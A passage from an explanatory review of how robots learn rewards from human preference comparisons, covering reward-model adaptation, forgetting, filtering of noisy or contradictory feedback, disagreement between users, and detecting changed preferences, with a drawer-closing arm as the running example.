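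D = √((1 − ρ) / 2).

It is 0 for equivalent rewards, 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites.

Marta and colleagues measured the distance between each adapted reward model and the original reward in the drawer task. The distance was 0.216 for FLoRA, 0.257 for SURF, 0.311 for co-training and 0.327 for fine-tuning. Solving the distance formula for ρ gives correlations of 0.91, 0.87, 0.81 and 0.79, respectively.

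FLoRA's model therefore stayed closest to the original, but closeness alone isn't the aim, since a model that ignored the new preference completely would have a distance of zero. The distance to the sum of the original and style rewards would be a better test of a refinement, but Marta and colleagues do not report it.

The small gaps between these values may also be unreliable. EPIC's first step pairs states at random, which includes jumps that no real arm could make. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this evaluates learned rewards outside their training data, where they are inaccurate.

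Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance limits how much reward a robot can lose by maximising the wrong function. But at FLoRA's distance and the drawer experiments' discount factor of 0.99, their formula for a finite number of states puts that limit at more than three times what the robot would collect in total at a typical reward per step. *STARC* (2023) proves that no metric of this type offers a stricter guarantee, called "soundness", which relates the possible loss to the gap between the best and worst policies.

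### A reward model that stops learning

Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025), in *Residual Reward Models*, describe the opposite failure. They trained a reward model on demonstrations of a simulated arm pressing a button, then continued training it on comparisons. The resulting policy stalled at 20 per cent success. The reward model had hardly changed, because its gradients, which determine how far each training step moves the weights, fell almost to zero as soon as training on the comparisons began.

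Cao and colleagues attribute the collapse of the gradients to the switch between two kinds of loss. Training on demonstrations minimised squared error, while training on comparisons minimised cross-entropy, and the two losses produce gradients of different size and direction. Marta and colleagues used the comparison loss in both phases, which may explain why their fine-tuned model changed too much rather than too little. However, the gradient measurements come from a single task and show when the collapse happened more clearly than why.

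A residual reward model avoids the switch by never retraining the old reward. It adds a learned correction to a fixed prior reward r₀:

r(s, a) = r₀(s, a) + r′(s, a, r₀(s, a)).

The correction r′ is a neural network that learns only from comparisons. It takes the prior's value as one of its inputs and outputs a number between −1 and 1. The prior can be a formula written by a designer, code written by a language model, or a reward learned from demonstrations.

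Suppose the prior gives 0.5 per step for closing the drawer from either side and −0.5 for leaving it open. To learn the owner's preference, the correction could add 0.3 on the right and subtract 0.3 on the left. As with FLoRA, her answers don't control the correction when the drawer stays open. It could add 1 there, giving the open drawer the same 0.5 as an uncorrected closing. The bound on the correction limits the damage, because no correction could reverse the order of two outcomes that the prior separated by more than 2 points per step. But people also couldn't correct a mistake in the prior across a gap that large, so Cao and colleagues scale down any prior with a much larger spread than the correction.

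In eight simulated tasks with a scripted teacher, residual models learned faster than *PEBBLE*. When the teacher flipped 10 per cent of its answers in the button task, the residual model with a hand-written prior reached 98.8 per cent success, compared with 16 per cent for a standard method. With 15 per cent flipped, success fell to 46 per cent and 2.3 per cent respectively.

Five volunteers also gave 400 answers for a window-opening task, and the residual model again learned faster. Their screen showed each clip's total reward as a reference for difficult choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that showing people such numbers can shift their answers towards the measure shown. However, Cao and colleagues give examples in which most volunteers chose the clip with the lower total.

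Policies trained in simulation were then run on a real Franka arm, which had to pick up a cube and bring it to a target. Those trained with the residual model succeeded in 95 per cent of attempts, while those trained with *PEBBLE* never did. Both methods learned from scripted answers. In all these experiments, the prior was a rough version of the same task that the comparisons taught. The experiments therefore show that a fixed prior reduces the feedback needed, but they don't test whether a robot keeps an old task while it learns a new style.

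### Training on old and new answers together

Co-training supplies the missing information. If the pool still contains comparisons between open and closed drawers, the loss increases when the reward model starts to score open drawers higher.

In the experiments of Marta and colleagues, co-training kept more of the original return than fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 cases and less in the other, the drawer with 200 answers. FLoRA kept more than co-training in 11 cases, though often only slightly more, while co-training did better on style in seven. Neither of these two methods is clearly superior, so the choice may depend on whether the old comparisons are available. Marta and colleagues consider access to them unrealistic for many pre-trained robots. The owner of a new robot arm, for example, might receive the manufacturer's reward model without the comparisons used to train it.

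Research on language models more strongly supports keeping old answers. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of feedback with a large reward model in place of human judges. In each round they trained a new, smaller reward model on the latest answers only, on all answers so far, or on a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Using all the answers gave by far the best results, as scored by the large model, but training took more computation each round.

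The simulated judge in that study never changed its preferences, so its old answers stayed valid. The result therefore applies to improvement and refinement, where old answers also stay valid. If an owner reversed their position, the learner would have to discard the outdated preferences before co-training, which would otherwise preserve what the owner wants to change.

Wolf and colleagues found that restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover if they had learned to exploit an early reward model's errors. But restarting limited how far the policy could improve, and a physical robot would also have to repeat much of its practice.

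A robot may be able to rehearse old skills even if the old training data are gone. *Dream to Remember* (2026) freezes the robot's policy, steers it with a small added module, and practises old skills in a world model, a network that predicts what the robot would see. It needs only a few stored images per task to start each imagined attempt. On two simulated benchmarks and a real Franka arm, the method matched fine-tuning on the new task and preserved old skills substantially better. The world model's predictions could be good enough for rehearsing a skill even when they were too inaccurate for learning one.

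### Can the policy forget too?

Even with a perfect reward model, a robot could lose old skills as its policy changes. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared two ways of teaching a trained model something new. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates outside examples. In online reinforcement learning, it tries the task and learns from a reward for success. They trained OpenVLA, a large robot policy that takes camera images and instructions in words, to pick up a can in simulation, and checked whether it could still open and close drawers. Reinforcement learning left the old skills nearly intact, while supervised fine-tuning weakened them as the policy learned the new one. Tests on three language tasks showed the same pattern.

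They looked for a quantity that predicts the loss and settled on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old policy π₀ and the new policy π:

KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ π₀(a) · ln(π₀(a) / π(a)).

The sum runs over the possible actions, and the researchers averaged it over situations from the new task. In a small image-recognition experiment, a curve based on this divergence explained 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Measures of how much the network's weights had changed explained 34 to 58 per cent. In the language models, the divergence explained 71 per cent.

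Online learning keeps the divergence small because the robot starts from its own behaviour. Suppose the arm closes the drawer from the left in 70 per cent of attempts, pushes it straight from the right in 20 per cent, and hooks it from the right in 10 per cent. The owner now accepts only closings from the right. If the arm learns from its own acceptable attempts, it still pushes twice as often as it hooks. If it imitates demonstrations that all show the hook, it moves further from its original behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the divergence in the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π₀), which predicted forgetting almost as well in the image experiment. In this example, that divergence is 1.20 for the arm's own attempts and 2.30 for the demonstrations.

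This is a reason to be wary of teaching a refinement by imitation alone. It also casts some doubt on the idea that changing few weights is protective in itself, although Shenfeld and colleagues studied policies and classifiers rather than reward models. But online learning doesn't repair a damaged reward. Marta and colleagues also trained their policies with online reinforcement learning, and after fine-tuning the policies lost the task because they were maximising the wrong scores. Those policies learned from a replay buffer of old experience, though, and Shenfeld and colleagues did not test online algorithms of that type.

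*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) combines online reinforcement learning with low-rank adaptation and describes large robot policies as natural continual learners. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports that broad pre-training helps these policies resist forgetting. These findings may not apply to a reward model with three small layers, such as the one that FLoRA adapted.

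### When the task itself changes

Freezing the old reward helps only while that reward is still right. If the owner now wants the drawer left open, FLoRA's frozen weights still reward a closed one. The correction must cancel that reward in every relevant state before it can establish the new goal, and 200 comparisons cover few of those states. Wherever the correction is too weak, the robot is still rewarded for closing the drawer. Marta and colleagues acknowledge that low-rank matrices may not be enough, even at a high rank, if a model has to change a lot. The problem with co-training is different, because the old answers now contradict the new ones.

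A large amount of feedback can overcome a wrong prior. Cao and colleagues reversed the sign of a hand-written prior, so that it penalised progress towards the goal. The residual network learned to treat low prior values as good, and the robot still reached 100 per cent success at pressing the button. On the door-unlocking task, it learned more slowly than *PEBBLE*, which had no prior. These tests allowed 5,000 scripted answers, far more than an owner would give. A reversed sign is also unusually easy to correct, because one rule fixes it everywhere.

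For a new task, Hejna and Sadigh carry over what several tasks have in common instead of the reward for any one of them. They use model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which searches for starting weights ψ from which a reward model can learn quickly:

1. For each of ten earlier tasks, the program takes a trial step from ψ that reduces the loss on that task's comparisons: ψᵢ = ψ − α · ∇Lᵢ(ψ).
2. It calculates the loss that remains after the step, Lᵢ(ψᵢ).
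3. It changes ψ to reduce the sum of these remaining losses, then repeats the process.

The starting weights don't have to score any task well, as long as a few training steps can turn them into a model that does so for a given task. For a household arm, they might encode that the hand must first reach the handle, without favouring an open or a closed drawer. After the owner says "leave it open", the program would train from these weights using only the new answers. It could keep the old reward model separately in case the owner wants the drawer closed again.

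This approach needed far less feedback than *PEBBLE*, yet reached nearly 100 per cent success in almost all of six new simulated tasks. On a real Franka arm, policies trained on scripted answers pushed a block to an average of 19 centimetres from one new target and 6 centimetres from another, compared with 28 and 17 for *PEBBLE*.

When real people answered the questions, *PEBBLE* could not learn to close a window, while the pre-trained reward model made progress. People had trouble with many questions because the program chose pairs on which its models disagreed, and the two options in these pairs often looked identical. Hejna and Sadigh let people skip such pairs and included more randomly chosen ones.

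Experience from earlier tasks can also hinder learning. In a door-closing task, *PEBBLE* made good progress because slamming the arm into the door was enough to close it, whereas the pre-trained reward favoured grasping the handle first. Hejna and Sadigh expect training from scratch to work better if a new task differs greatly from the earlier ones.

Inferring a new reward from a handful of answers, without retraining the model, would be quicker still. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* proves that this is impossible for a person whose reward the model hasn't encountered before if the answers show only which option the person chose, even with unlimited data. Recording how long people take to answer makes this inference possible in theory. Hejna and Sadigh's method retrains the weights for each new task, so the proof doesn't rule it out.

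## Should a learner distrust feedback that disagrees with its model?

After several rounds of training, a robot's reward model makes a firm prediction about most comparisons. If the drawer's owner then gives an answer that the model had given a very low probability, she may have clicked the wrong clip, or the model may be wrong about her preferences. Which explanation is more likely depends on how often people make mistakes. The simplest way to measure that is to ask them the same question twice.

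### How consistent are people?

Bachiller, Rodriguez-Criado and colleagues (2021), in *A Graph Neural Network to Model Disruption in Human-Aware Robot Navigation*, showed viewers four-second simulations of a robot driving through a room with people in it. The viewers scored the last second of each from 0 to 100 on two questions: whether the robot avoided disturbing anyone, and whether it also moved efficiently towards its goal. Four of the viewers each scored 200 duplicate scenes. The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near misses and is 1 for identical scores and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When they compared these viewers' scores with their own earlier ones, kappa was 0.81 to 0.88 on the first question and 0.71 to 0.76 on the second.

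Three of the four viewers agreed with one another on disturbance at 0.75 to 0.85, almost as well as they agreed with their own repeated scores. On efficiency, one viewer agreed slightly better with another viewer (0.74) than with their own repeated scores (0.71). The fourth viewer's repeated scores for disturbance agreed at 0.81, but their agreement with the other three viewers' scores was only 0.56 to 0.63. If a program pooled all four sets of scores, much of the apparent noise would come from this viewer's consistent but different opinion.

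A larger group was much less consistent. Bachiller-Burgos, Bernardet and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking*, asked 49 people to rate videos of whole robot journeys, and showed five control questions twice. Of the 34 people who answered all the control questions, eight had a kappa below 0.1 on the repeats, which is hardly better than chance. The researchers discarded their ratings, along with those of six people who fell short of a minimum agreement with the group's average. This left 22 raters, so two people must have failed both tests.

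Five repeated questions are too few to judge anyone precisely, and the researchers acknowledge that small changes in a person's answers could shift the result a lot. Their second test also removes people who consistently hold an unusual view. That may be reasonable for a general standard of good robot navigation, but a household robot has to suit its owner, even one with unusual taste.

There is less evidence on manipulation. *PrefMoE* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes people's comparisons of simulated arm movements, such as closing a drawer, as mostly consistent, but gives no figures from repeated judgments. The navigation figures can't substitute for them, because agreement between ratings doesn't show how often someone would reverse a comparison.

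### Scripted mistakes and the usual filter

Researchers mostly study mistakes by scripting them. B-Pref, a benchmark that the authors of *PEBBLE* published with Anca Dragan in 2021, starts with a program that knows the true reward and gives it human-like faults:

- Randomness: it chooses the better clip with a probability given by the Bradley–Terry formula.
- Error: it reverses a fixed share of its answers.
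- Short-sightedness: it gives more weight to the end of a clip than to the beginning.
- Skipping: it declines to answer if neither clip shows enough of the desired behaviour.
- Ties: it calls two clips equal if their rewards are close.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* that performance with *PEBBLE* dropped by about 20 per cent when one answer in ten was wrong.

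The usual remedy is to treat answers that the current model finds improbable as mistakes. RIME, which Cheng and colleagues introduced in 2024, is the best-known example. It relies on the fact that correct answers tend to support one another, so a network usually learns them before it learns the exceptions. Yuan and colleagues adapted it to a fixed set of answers. On each pass through the data, the filter works as follows:

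1. It calculates the divergence between each answer and the model's prediction. For a clear verdict, this is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave that verdict.
2. It keeps answers whose divergence is below a threshold. The threshold is generous at first and becomes stricter as training continues.
3. It leaves out answers above the threshold.
4. If the divergence exceeds 6.9, it reverses the answer instead. At that point the model had given the verdict a probability of less than one in a thousand.
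5. It updates the model, restores the original answers and starts again, so an answer left out on one pass can return on the next.

Filtering feedback that disagrees with the model works well against random errors. Yuan and colleagues reversed additional answers at random in simulated locomotion tasks. For every further 10 per cent reversed, the filtered model's performance fell by about 2.5 points, compared with 6.8 for a more sophisticated model without a filter. The filtered model started about 10 points behind but had overtaken the other by the time an additional 30 per cent of answers were reversed.

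However, such a filter cannot distinguish a sincere change of preference from an error. Suppose the reward model scores closing the drawer from the right 3 points higher than closing it from the left. If the owner now chooses the left, the model gives her answer a probability of about 5 per cent, so its divergence is 3.05. With a threshold of 2.5, the program ignores her answer. If the lead is 7 points, the divergence is 7.0 and the program reverses her answer, recording her choice of the left as another preference for the right.

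If the program ignores an answer, the model doesn't change, so the teacher's next request for the left will look just as improbable. If the program pooled all her answers without a filter, the new ones could eventually outweigh the old, but a filter may prevent this. The risk is greatest if she has taught the robot carefully, because careful teaching makes the model confident. The divergence depends only on the answer and the prediction, so the program would need other evidence to tell a mistake from a change of mind, such as whether she keeps giving the same new answer.

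A filter can also discard useful answers from people who haven't changed their minds. In tests on five simulated manipulation tasks with comparisons from ten people, Yuan and colleagues found that the filter did worse than a plain reward model on three tasks and better on two. Average success rates were nearly equal, at 62.5 and 62.7 per cent. They suspect that the answers the filter removed were often judgments of difficult cases, such as the moment between reaching for an object and pushing it, rather than mistakes. The two models differed little compared with the variation between runs, so the tests mainly show that filtering brought no clear benefit when the answers were already good.

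### Errors that follow a pattern

Most tests of filters reverse answers at random, but people are more likely to make mistakes when two clips look alike. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Kethireddy and Das, 2026) therefore tests errors whose probability depends on the clips. The scripted teacher made mistakes about pairs of similar movements in one version, and about pairs to which the current reward model gave almost the same total in another. Other versions combined these two patterns or used different ones, such as errors about pairs in which the robot's joints exerted very different forces.

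The table shows how a simulated two-legged running robot, HalfCheetah, performed after training with RIME. The figures are average returns over five runs.

| Pairs with wrong answers | 10% wrong | 20% wrong | 30% wrong | 40% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 652 | 555 | 473 | 309 |
| Similar movements | 585 | 568 | 381 | 270 |
| Nearly equal predicted reward | 550 | 455 | 182 | 2 |
| Both combined | 562 | 508 | 295 | 0 |

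When 40 per cent of the answers were wrong, the robot still learned something if the errors were random, but practically nothing if they concerned pairs that the model scored almost equally. A filter can't detect errors on such pairs. If the model gives one clip a 52 per cent chance of winning, the right answer has a divergence of 0.65 and the wrong one 0.73, so both pass. Together, the uncaught errors can push the model in the wrong direction, and the filter will then use that model to check later answers.

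When 10 per cent of answers were wrong, patterned errors led to lower returns than random ones in 20 of 24 cases across three simulated robots and eight error patterns. The effect varied between robots. For a simulated walking robot with 30 per cent errors, errors about nearly equal pairs did less harm than random ones, giving a return of 498 rather than 363. Errors about similar movements can also be fairly harmless, because similar movements usually deserve similar rewards. With 40 per cent errors, the walking robot's return was 360 when the errors concerned similar movements and 120 when they were random.

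Li and colleagues also claim that methods without a filter often did better than RIME, but their comparison only partly supports this. They tested RIME against three unfiltered methods and report that it missed first place in 94 per cent of cases for the running robot, 63 per cent for the walking robot and 56 per cent for a four-legged one. Four equally good methods would each miss first place in 75 per cent of cases, so RIME did worse than that on the running robot but better on the other two.

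Whether people make errors of this kind remains to be tested. Li and colleagues replaced the human teacher with a vision-language model, a program that answers questions about images. The smallest version got 46 per cent of comparisons wrong when judging a cart that had to balance a pole. The robot still learned the task much better than with the same share of random errors, because most mistakes concerned images that looked alike. None of the versions answered well enough in a harder task, pushing a football into a goal with a robot arm.

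The results still matter for choosing questions. Many systems ask about pairs on which their reward models disagree, but Hejna and Sadigh found that the two options in these pairs often look identical to people. These systems therefore question the owner where she is most likely to make a mistake and a filter is least likely to detect it.

### Voting on rewards instead of answers

Batch cutting doesn't require the program to decide which answers are wrong. Xie and colleagues start with the space of all rewards the reward network can represent. Each comparison cuts away the rewards that rank the two clips the other way, leaving those compatible with all the answers so far. The person's true reward always remains if all the answers are correct, but a single false answer removes it permanently.

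To prevent this, the program groups the answers into batches of ten and gives each candidate reward one vote for every answer it matches. The designer decides in advance what share of false answers to tolerate. With a tolerance of 20 per cent, a candidate needs at least eight votes to be kept. The true reward gets a vote from every correct answer, so it is kept after any batch with no more than two errors. This tolerance also leaves more wrong rewards in the space after each batch, so the program may need more questions.

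A neural network has too many possible settings to check them all, so the program works with 16 sample networks. It adjusts them until they satisfy the votes from all batches, then replaces any that still fail with slightly altered copies of the rest. The robot plans its movements using the networks' average reward. For the next batch, the program selects pairs on which the networks disagree, so that each answer rules out some of the possible settings.

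Xie and colleagues compared this method with a learner based on *PEBBLE* on three simulated tasks. The table gives average returns over five runs. The "true reward" column gives the same planner's returns when it used the true reward.

| Task | True reward | *PEBBLE*-style, no errors | Batch cutting, no errors | *PEBBLE*-style, 30% wrong | Batch cutting, 30% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole | 149 | 143 | 138 | 43 | 111 |
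| Walking | 473 | 444 | 459 | 277 | 417 |
| Humanoid standing up | 210 | 107 | 135 | 69 | 107 |

The two methods did about equally well on the first two tasks when all answers were correct. When 30 per cent of the answers were wrong, batch cutting kept 91 per cent of its return on the walking task, while the other method kept 62 per cent. Batch cutting also did better at turning a cube with a simulated hand, whether or not some answers were wrong.

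These conditions were favourable because a program reversed the same share of answers in every batch, and the researchers set the tolerance to exactly that share. An owner might make no mistakes in one batch and five in the next, and nobody would know the right tolerance. In a separate test of the walking task with 20 per cent errors, a tolerance of 30 per cent worked about as well as the exact one, while a tolerance of zero did much worse, so guessing somewhat too high seems safe. Xie and colleagues did not compare their method with RIME, so the results don't show which handles errors better.

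Neither method can adapt if the owner changes her mind. The space of surviving rewards can only shrink, so once it contains only rewards that favour the right side, it cannot represent a later preference for the left. The choice of questions makes this worse, because if all the sample networks rate the right side higher, the program stops presenting questions about the two sides, and the owner gets no opportunity to say that she now prefers the left.

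### When people disagree with each other

The fourth viewer in the navigation study shows why a program should not treat disagreement between people as error. Suppose the owner likes the arm to push the drawer from the right and her partner likes it to push from the left. Each gives their favourite side a value of 9, the middle 0 and the other side −11. The average reward is then −1 for each side and 0 for the middle. A robot that maximises this average pushes from the middle, which is neither person's first choice. If it could identify which person it was working for, it could push from that person's favourite side and earn a reward of 9 each time.

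A reward model trained on pooled comparisons may not even find this compromise, because the comparisons record only which option won, not by how much. The owner ranks the closings right, middle, left, and her partner ranks them in the reverse order, so they disagree about every pair. If they answer equally often, the best fit gives all three closings the same score, and the robot's choice depends on some accidental difference.

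#### Trust that can turn negative

If the program knows who gave each answer, it can learn how far to trust each person. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, do this by adding a trust value α for each person to the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α · (R(A) − R(B)))).

Suppose A is 1 point better than B. A person with a trust value of 1 chooses A with the usual probability of 73 per cent. With a value of 0, the probability is 50 per cent, so the person's answers contain no information about the reward. With a value of −1, it is 27 per cent, so the person tends to choose the worse clip, and the program can learn by reversing answers that a filter would throw away.

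The program learns the trust values and the shared reward at the same time, which leaves their signs ambiguous. If every reward and every trust value changed sign, the predictions would stay the same, but the robot would do the opposite of what people want. Hosseini and colleagues therefore start with equal trust in everyone and a reward of zero for everything. The first training steps then follow the majority, and the trust values begin to differ afterwards.

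In tests on artificial data with three reliable sources and one that gave opposite answers, this starting point led to the right reward in all 200 runs. Starting with large random rewards did so in 36 per cent of runs. With one reliable source and three opposed ones, the method always learned the reverse of the true reward. The method also worked on simulated robots trained with four scripted experts, one of whom favoured the worse clip. When an arm had to sweep an object into a hole, the method reached about 85 per cent success and RIME about half that, while PEBBLE stayed near zero. The advantage was smaller when the fourth expert gave uninformative answers instead.

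But a partner with different tastes is not an unreliable expert. If he gets a negative trust value because he likes the left side, the program uses his answers as evidence of what the owner wants and ignores his own preference. A single trust value also can't describe two people who agree the drawer should be closed but disagree about the side. Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that trust would have to depend on context.

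The tests also suggest that the program might learn to ignore an owner who changes her mind. Sources that gave opposite answers only some of the time got a trust value near zero or slightly above it. If her answers were not dated, an owner who first preferred the right and then the left would look much like such a source.

#### Separate rewards for groups of people

*Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* gives up the shared reward and learns one for each group of people with similar preferences. The users label single clips as good or bad. First, a network learns to describe movements by predicting how the robot's state will change, without using any of the labels, so wrong labels can't affect it. The program then repeats two steps:

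1. It assigns each user to the group whose reward best explains all of that user's labels.
2. It retrains each group's reward on the labels of its members. Other users' labels also count, but with a very small weight, so that a group with few members doesn't overfit.

The experiments used 30 scripted users who gave different weights to properties such as stability, direction and speed. With 50 labels per user and five groups, the method's groups were clearly more coherent than those of the best alternative (0.54 against 0.27 on a scale from −1 to 1). With two groups, they were only slightly more coherent (0.64 against 0.62).

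The researchers then trained a policy for each group on four simulated robots and measured how well it suited the users. Three or five groups gave better results than a single shared reward or a separate reward for each user, both on average and for the least satisfied 30 per cent. This largely held when B-Pref's faults changed 16 or 28 per cent of the labels. A shared reward mixes conflicting preferences, and a separate reward for each user has too few labels to learn from. In a home with two people, the program could therefore combine each person's answers with those of similar people elsewhere rather than with the other person's.

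The method assumes that a user belongs to one group throughout. If the owner changed her mind, the program would still assign her to a group based on all of her labels, old and new, until the new ones outweighed the old.

#### Several reward experts

*PrefMoE* is designed to represent different criteria without data on who gave which answer. Its reward model contains four "experts", small networks that score the same movement in different ways. Another network, the router, weights each expert's score based on the movement. For example, stability might count most for one kind of movement and progress for another. A penalty during training keeps the router from putting all the weight on one expert.

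Yuan and colleagues compared a model using four experts with the same model using one. On simulated locomotion, with comparisons from 100 people, using four experts raised the average score from 77.4 to 84.3. On the manipulation tasks, with ten people, it raised average success only from 73.4 to 74.6 per cent, and the four-expert model did better on three of the five tasks. The researchers attribute the larger gain on locomotion to the greater diversity of opinion among more people. In a locomotion test with a fixed number of comparisons, the advantage was negligible with ten people and much larger with 100.

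But the router's input includes only the movement, not the person judging it, so each clip still gets a single score. If the owner prefers the right and her partner prefers the left, the model can't match both preferences, however many experts it has. It may represent a group with mixed preferences better than a simpler model does, but it doesn't determine whose preference the robot should follow.

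### Weighting feedback by its agreement with the past

A program can also reduce the influence of surprising feedback without discarding it. *Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) describes a method by Cui and Niekum in which people mark parts of a robot's trajectory as good or bad. A confidence factor represents how likely their feedback is to be accurate, and Cui and Niekum recommend adjusting this factor based on how well the feedback agrees with earlier feedback.

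Giving contradictory answers less weight is gentler than filtering them out, but it favours old preferences in the same way. If a program counted each answer that contradicted earlier ones as half an answer, the drawer's owner would need 19 new answers instead of ten to outvote nine old ones, though she would at least succeed eventually. If the program instead lowered its confidence in her and reduced the weight of all her answers equally, the balance between old and new answers would not change.

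Schmittle and colleagues show that a learner can tolerate inaccurate feedback without identifying which feedback is wrong. They assume that following the feedback would close at least a fixed share, α, of the gap between the robot's action and the best one. The robot's total shortfall over T rounds then grows no faster than √T / α, so its average shortfall per round shrinks towards zero. If α is 0.5, for example, the limit on the average shortfall is twice as high as with perfect feedback, but it falls at the same rate. The proof also assumes that one setting of the policy's weights can satisfy nearly all the feedback. That may hold when a person corrects the robot clumsily, but not when she reverses her preference halfway through.

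*StROL* (Mehta, Meng and colleagues, 2023) improves the update rule itself, for robots that adjust their reward weights during an interaction. It treats the changing estimate of the weights as a moving system whose resting point is what the person really wants, and modifies the rule so that the estimate settles there for a wider range of inputs, including noisy and biased ones. If the owner changes her mind, the resting point moves, and such a rule could in principle follow it because it updates a current estimate and doesn't store old answers that her new ones would have to outweigh.

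## How can a learner notice that a person's preferences have changed?

A learner that allows for both wrong clicks and changes of mind can calculate which is more likely when a person gives an unexpected answer. Suppose someone has preferred for weeks that a robot arm push a drawer from the right, then chooses a clip in which it pushes from the left. A filter that drops unlikely answers would ignore this choice, and a reward model fitted to all the answers so far would hardly change.

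### How much does one surprising answer prove?

Suppose that a person changes a given preference between two sessions with a probability of c = 5 per cent, and that a share e = 10 per cent of answers are wrong. If k answers in the new session all contradict the old preference, Bayes' rule gives

P(changed) = c · (1 − e)^k / [c · (1 − e)^k + (1 − c) · e^k].

After one contradicting answer, the probability that the preference has changed is 0.05 · 0.9 / (0.05 · 0.9 + 0.95 · 0.1) = 0.045 / 0.14, or 32 per cent, so a mistake is still the more likely explanation. The probability rises to 81 per cent after two contradicting answers and 97 per cent after three. Each contradicting answer multiplies the odds of a change by 9, and each answer that repeats the old preference divides them by 9.

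With pooled answers, the owner had to choose the left ten times to outvote nine earlier choices of the right. With this formula, two or three new choices are enough, because one reward doesn't have to explain both periods. But the formula needs a realistic error rate. If one answer in five is wrong, three contradicting answers give a probability of only 77 per cent that the preference has changed.

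The formula also treats every error as a separate accident, whereas several errors can have one cause. An update to the owner's app might mirror the clips, so that every closing from the right looks like one from the left. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of sessions and makes every answer about the side wrong, while in all other sessions 5 per cent of answers are wrong at random. About one answer in ten is still wrong overall, but the probability of a change is very different:

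| Contradicting answers in one session | All errors independent | About half the errors from mirrored sessions |
|---|---|---|
| One | 32% | 33% |
| Two | 81% | 46% |
| Three | 97% | 46% |

The third answer does not raise the probability in the last column, because a mirrored screen explains a run of contradictions about as well as a change of mind does. A learner that treated errors as independent would calculate that a change of mind was almost certain when the odds were roughly even. More questions in the same session would not help. If the owner contradicts her old preference three more times on another day, the probability that she has changed her mind rises to 93 per cent, since the screen is unlikely to have been mirrored in both sessions.

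The calculation compares only two explanations, that the owner changed her mind or that she made a mistake. If her partner answers three questions on her phone, it gives a 97 per cent probability that the owner has changed her mind, even though she answered none of them.

### Giving recent data more weight

A simpler design gives data less weight as they age, on the assumption that they become less reliable, without trying to detect a change. In *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, Park and Collins (2026) do this for assistive devices such as exoskeletons, wearable robots that help people move. The user tries one control setting after another and compares each with the one before. From these trials and comparisons, the program learns one model that predicts how a setting affects the user's body and another that predicts how much the user values that effect.

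The first model needs recent data because people's bodies adapt to the device. Someone might reject a setting that tires them in the first hour and choose it in the fifth, even though they wanted the same effect throughout. If a program recorded only the settings, the person's preference would appear to have reversed.

Park and Collins give the observation from query i the weight

weight(i) = max{ exp(−[p(i) − p(now)]² / (2h²)), 0.0001 }, where p(i) = 1 − exp(−i/T).

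Here p estimates how far the user has adapted, T sets how quickly the user adapts, and h sets how fast an observation's weight falls as the user adapts further. Suppose T is 67, h is 0.2 and the user is at query 200. The observation from query 150 gets a weight of 0.96, and the one from query 20 gets 0.0025. The first observation would get 0.00002, but the floor raises it to 0.0001. The program then rescales all the weights so that they average one. The floor keeps old data in the calculation, but 10,000 observations at the floor count only as much as one at full weight, so they matter mainly where the program has no newer data.

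The program chooses the values of T and h that best predict observations it has set aside. In tests with 30 simulated users, whose adaptation was 95 per cent complete by query 200, the resulting weights predicted late outcomes better than equal weights did, and almost as well as weights based on the true rate of adaptation. The differences were modest because measurement noise limited how accurate any version could be. The scripted drift affected only the simulated bodies. Each user's reward stayed the same, and the comparisons kept equal weight, so the tests don't show how well recency weighting follows a changed preference.

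For the drawer, the same idea would mean weighting the comparisons by age. If each of the nine old answers for the right counts as 0.2, they total 1.8, and two new answers for the left outweigh them. But because the weights depend only on age, the owner's old answers about gentleness lose weight just as fast. If she once chose the gentle clip nine times and now clicks on the slam twice by mistake, the slam leads by 2 to 1.8. With equal weights, the gentle closing would still lead by nine to two.

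### Switching between modes

Some people alternate between preferences. The doctoral thesis *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) describes a driver whose car brakes to let another car merge. The delay frustrates the driver, who would rather close the gap next time. A learner with a single reward function would treat this change as noise. Bıyık instead assumes a fixed number of "modes", each with its own reward function, and learns both the reward functions and what makes people switch modes.

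The model combines two probabilities:

P(choice) = Σ P(mode | last experience) · P(choice | mode).

The model predicts a person's choice by adding up the predictions for each mode, weighted by the probability that she is in it. Suppose the drawer's owner has a calm mode, in which a gentle closing is worth 2 points more than a fast one, and a hurried mode, in which the fast one is worth 2 points more. She has just watched the arm move slowly, so the probability that she is in the hurried mode is 73 per cent. She would choose the fast closing with a probability of 0.88 in the hurried mode and 0.12 in the calm mode, so the model predicts that choice with a probability of 0.73 · 0.88 + 0.27 · 0.12, or about 68 per cent. If she does choose it, the probability that she is in the hurried mode rises to 95 per cent.

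The same answer also helps the learner judge which theory of her preferences is better. Under the theory that she has one reward and always values the gentle closing 2 points more, her choice had a probability of only 12 per cent. If the learner started with equal probabilities for both theories, it should now assign a probability of 85 per cent to the one with two modes.

Bıyık notes that pairwise comparisons may not be enough to separate several reward functions once their answers are mixed together. If the owner's ranking of the closings reversed every other day, her pooled answers would cancel out, as hers and her partner's did. Bıyık therefore asks questions in chains. The person watches a scene, chooses between continuations of it, and then chooses between continuations of the one they picked, so the learner can connect each choice to the experience before it.

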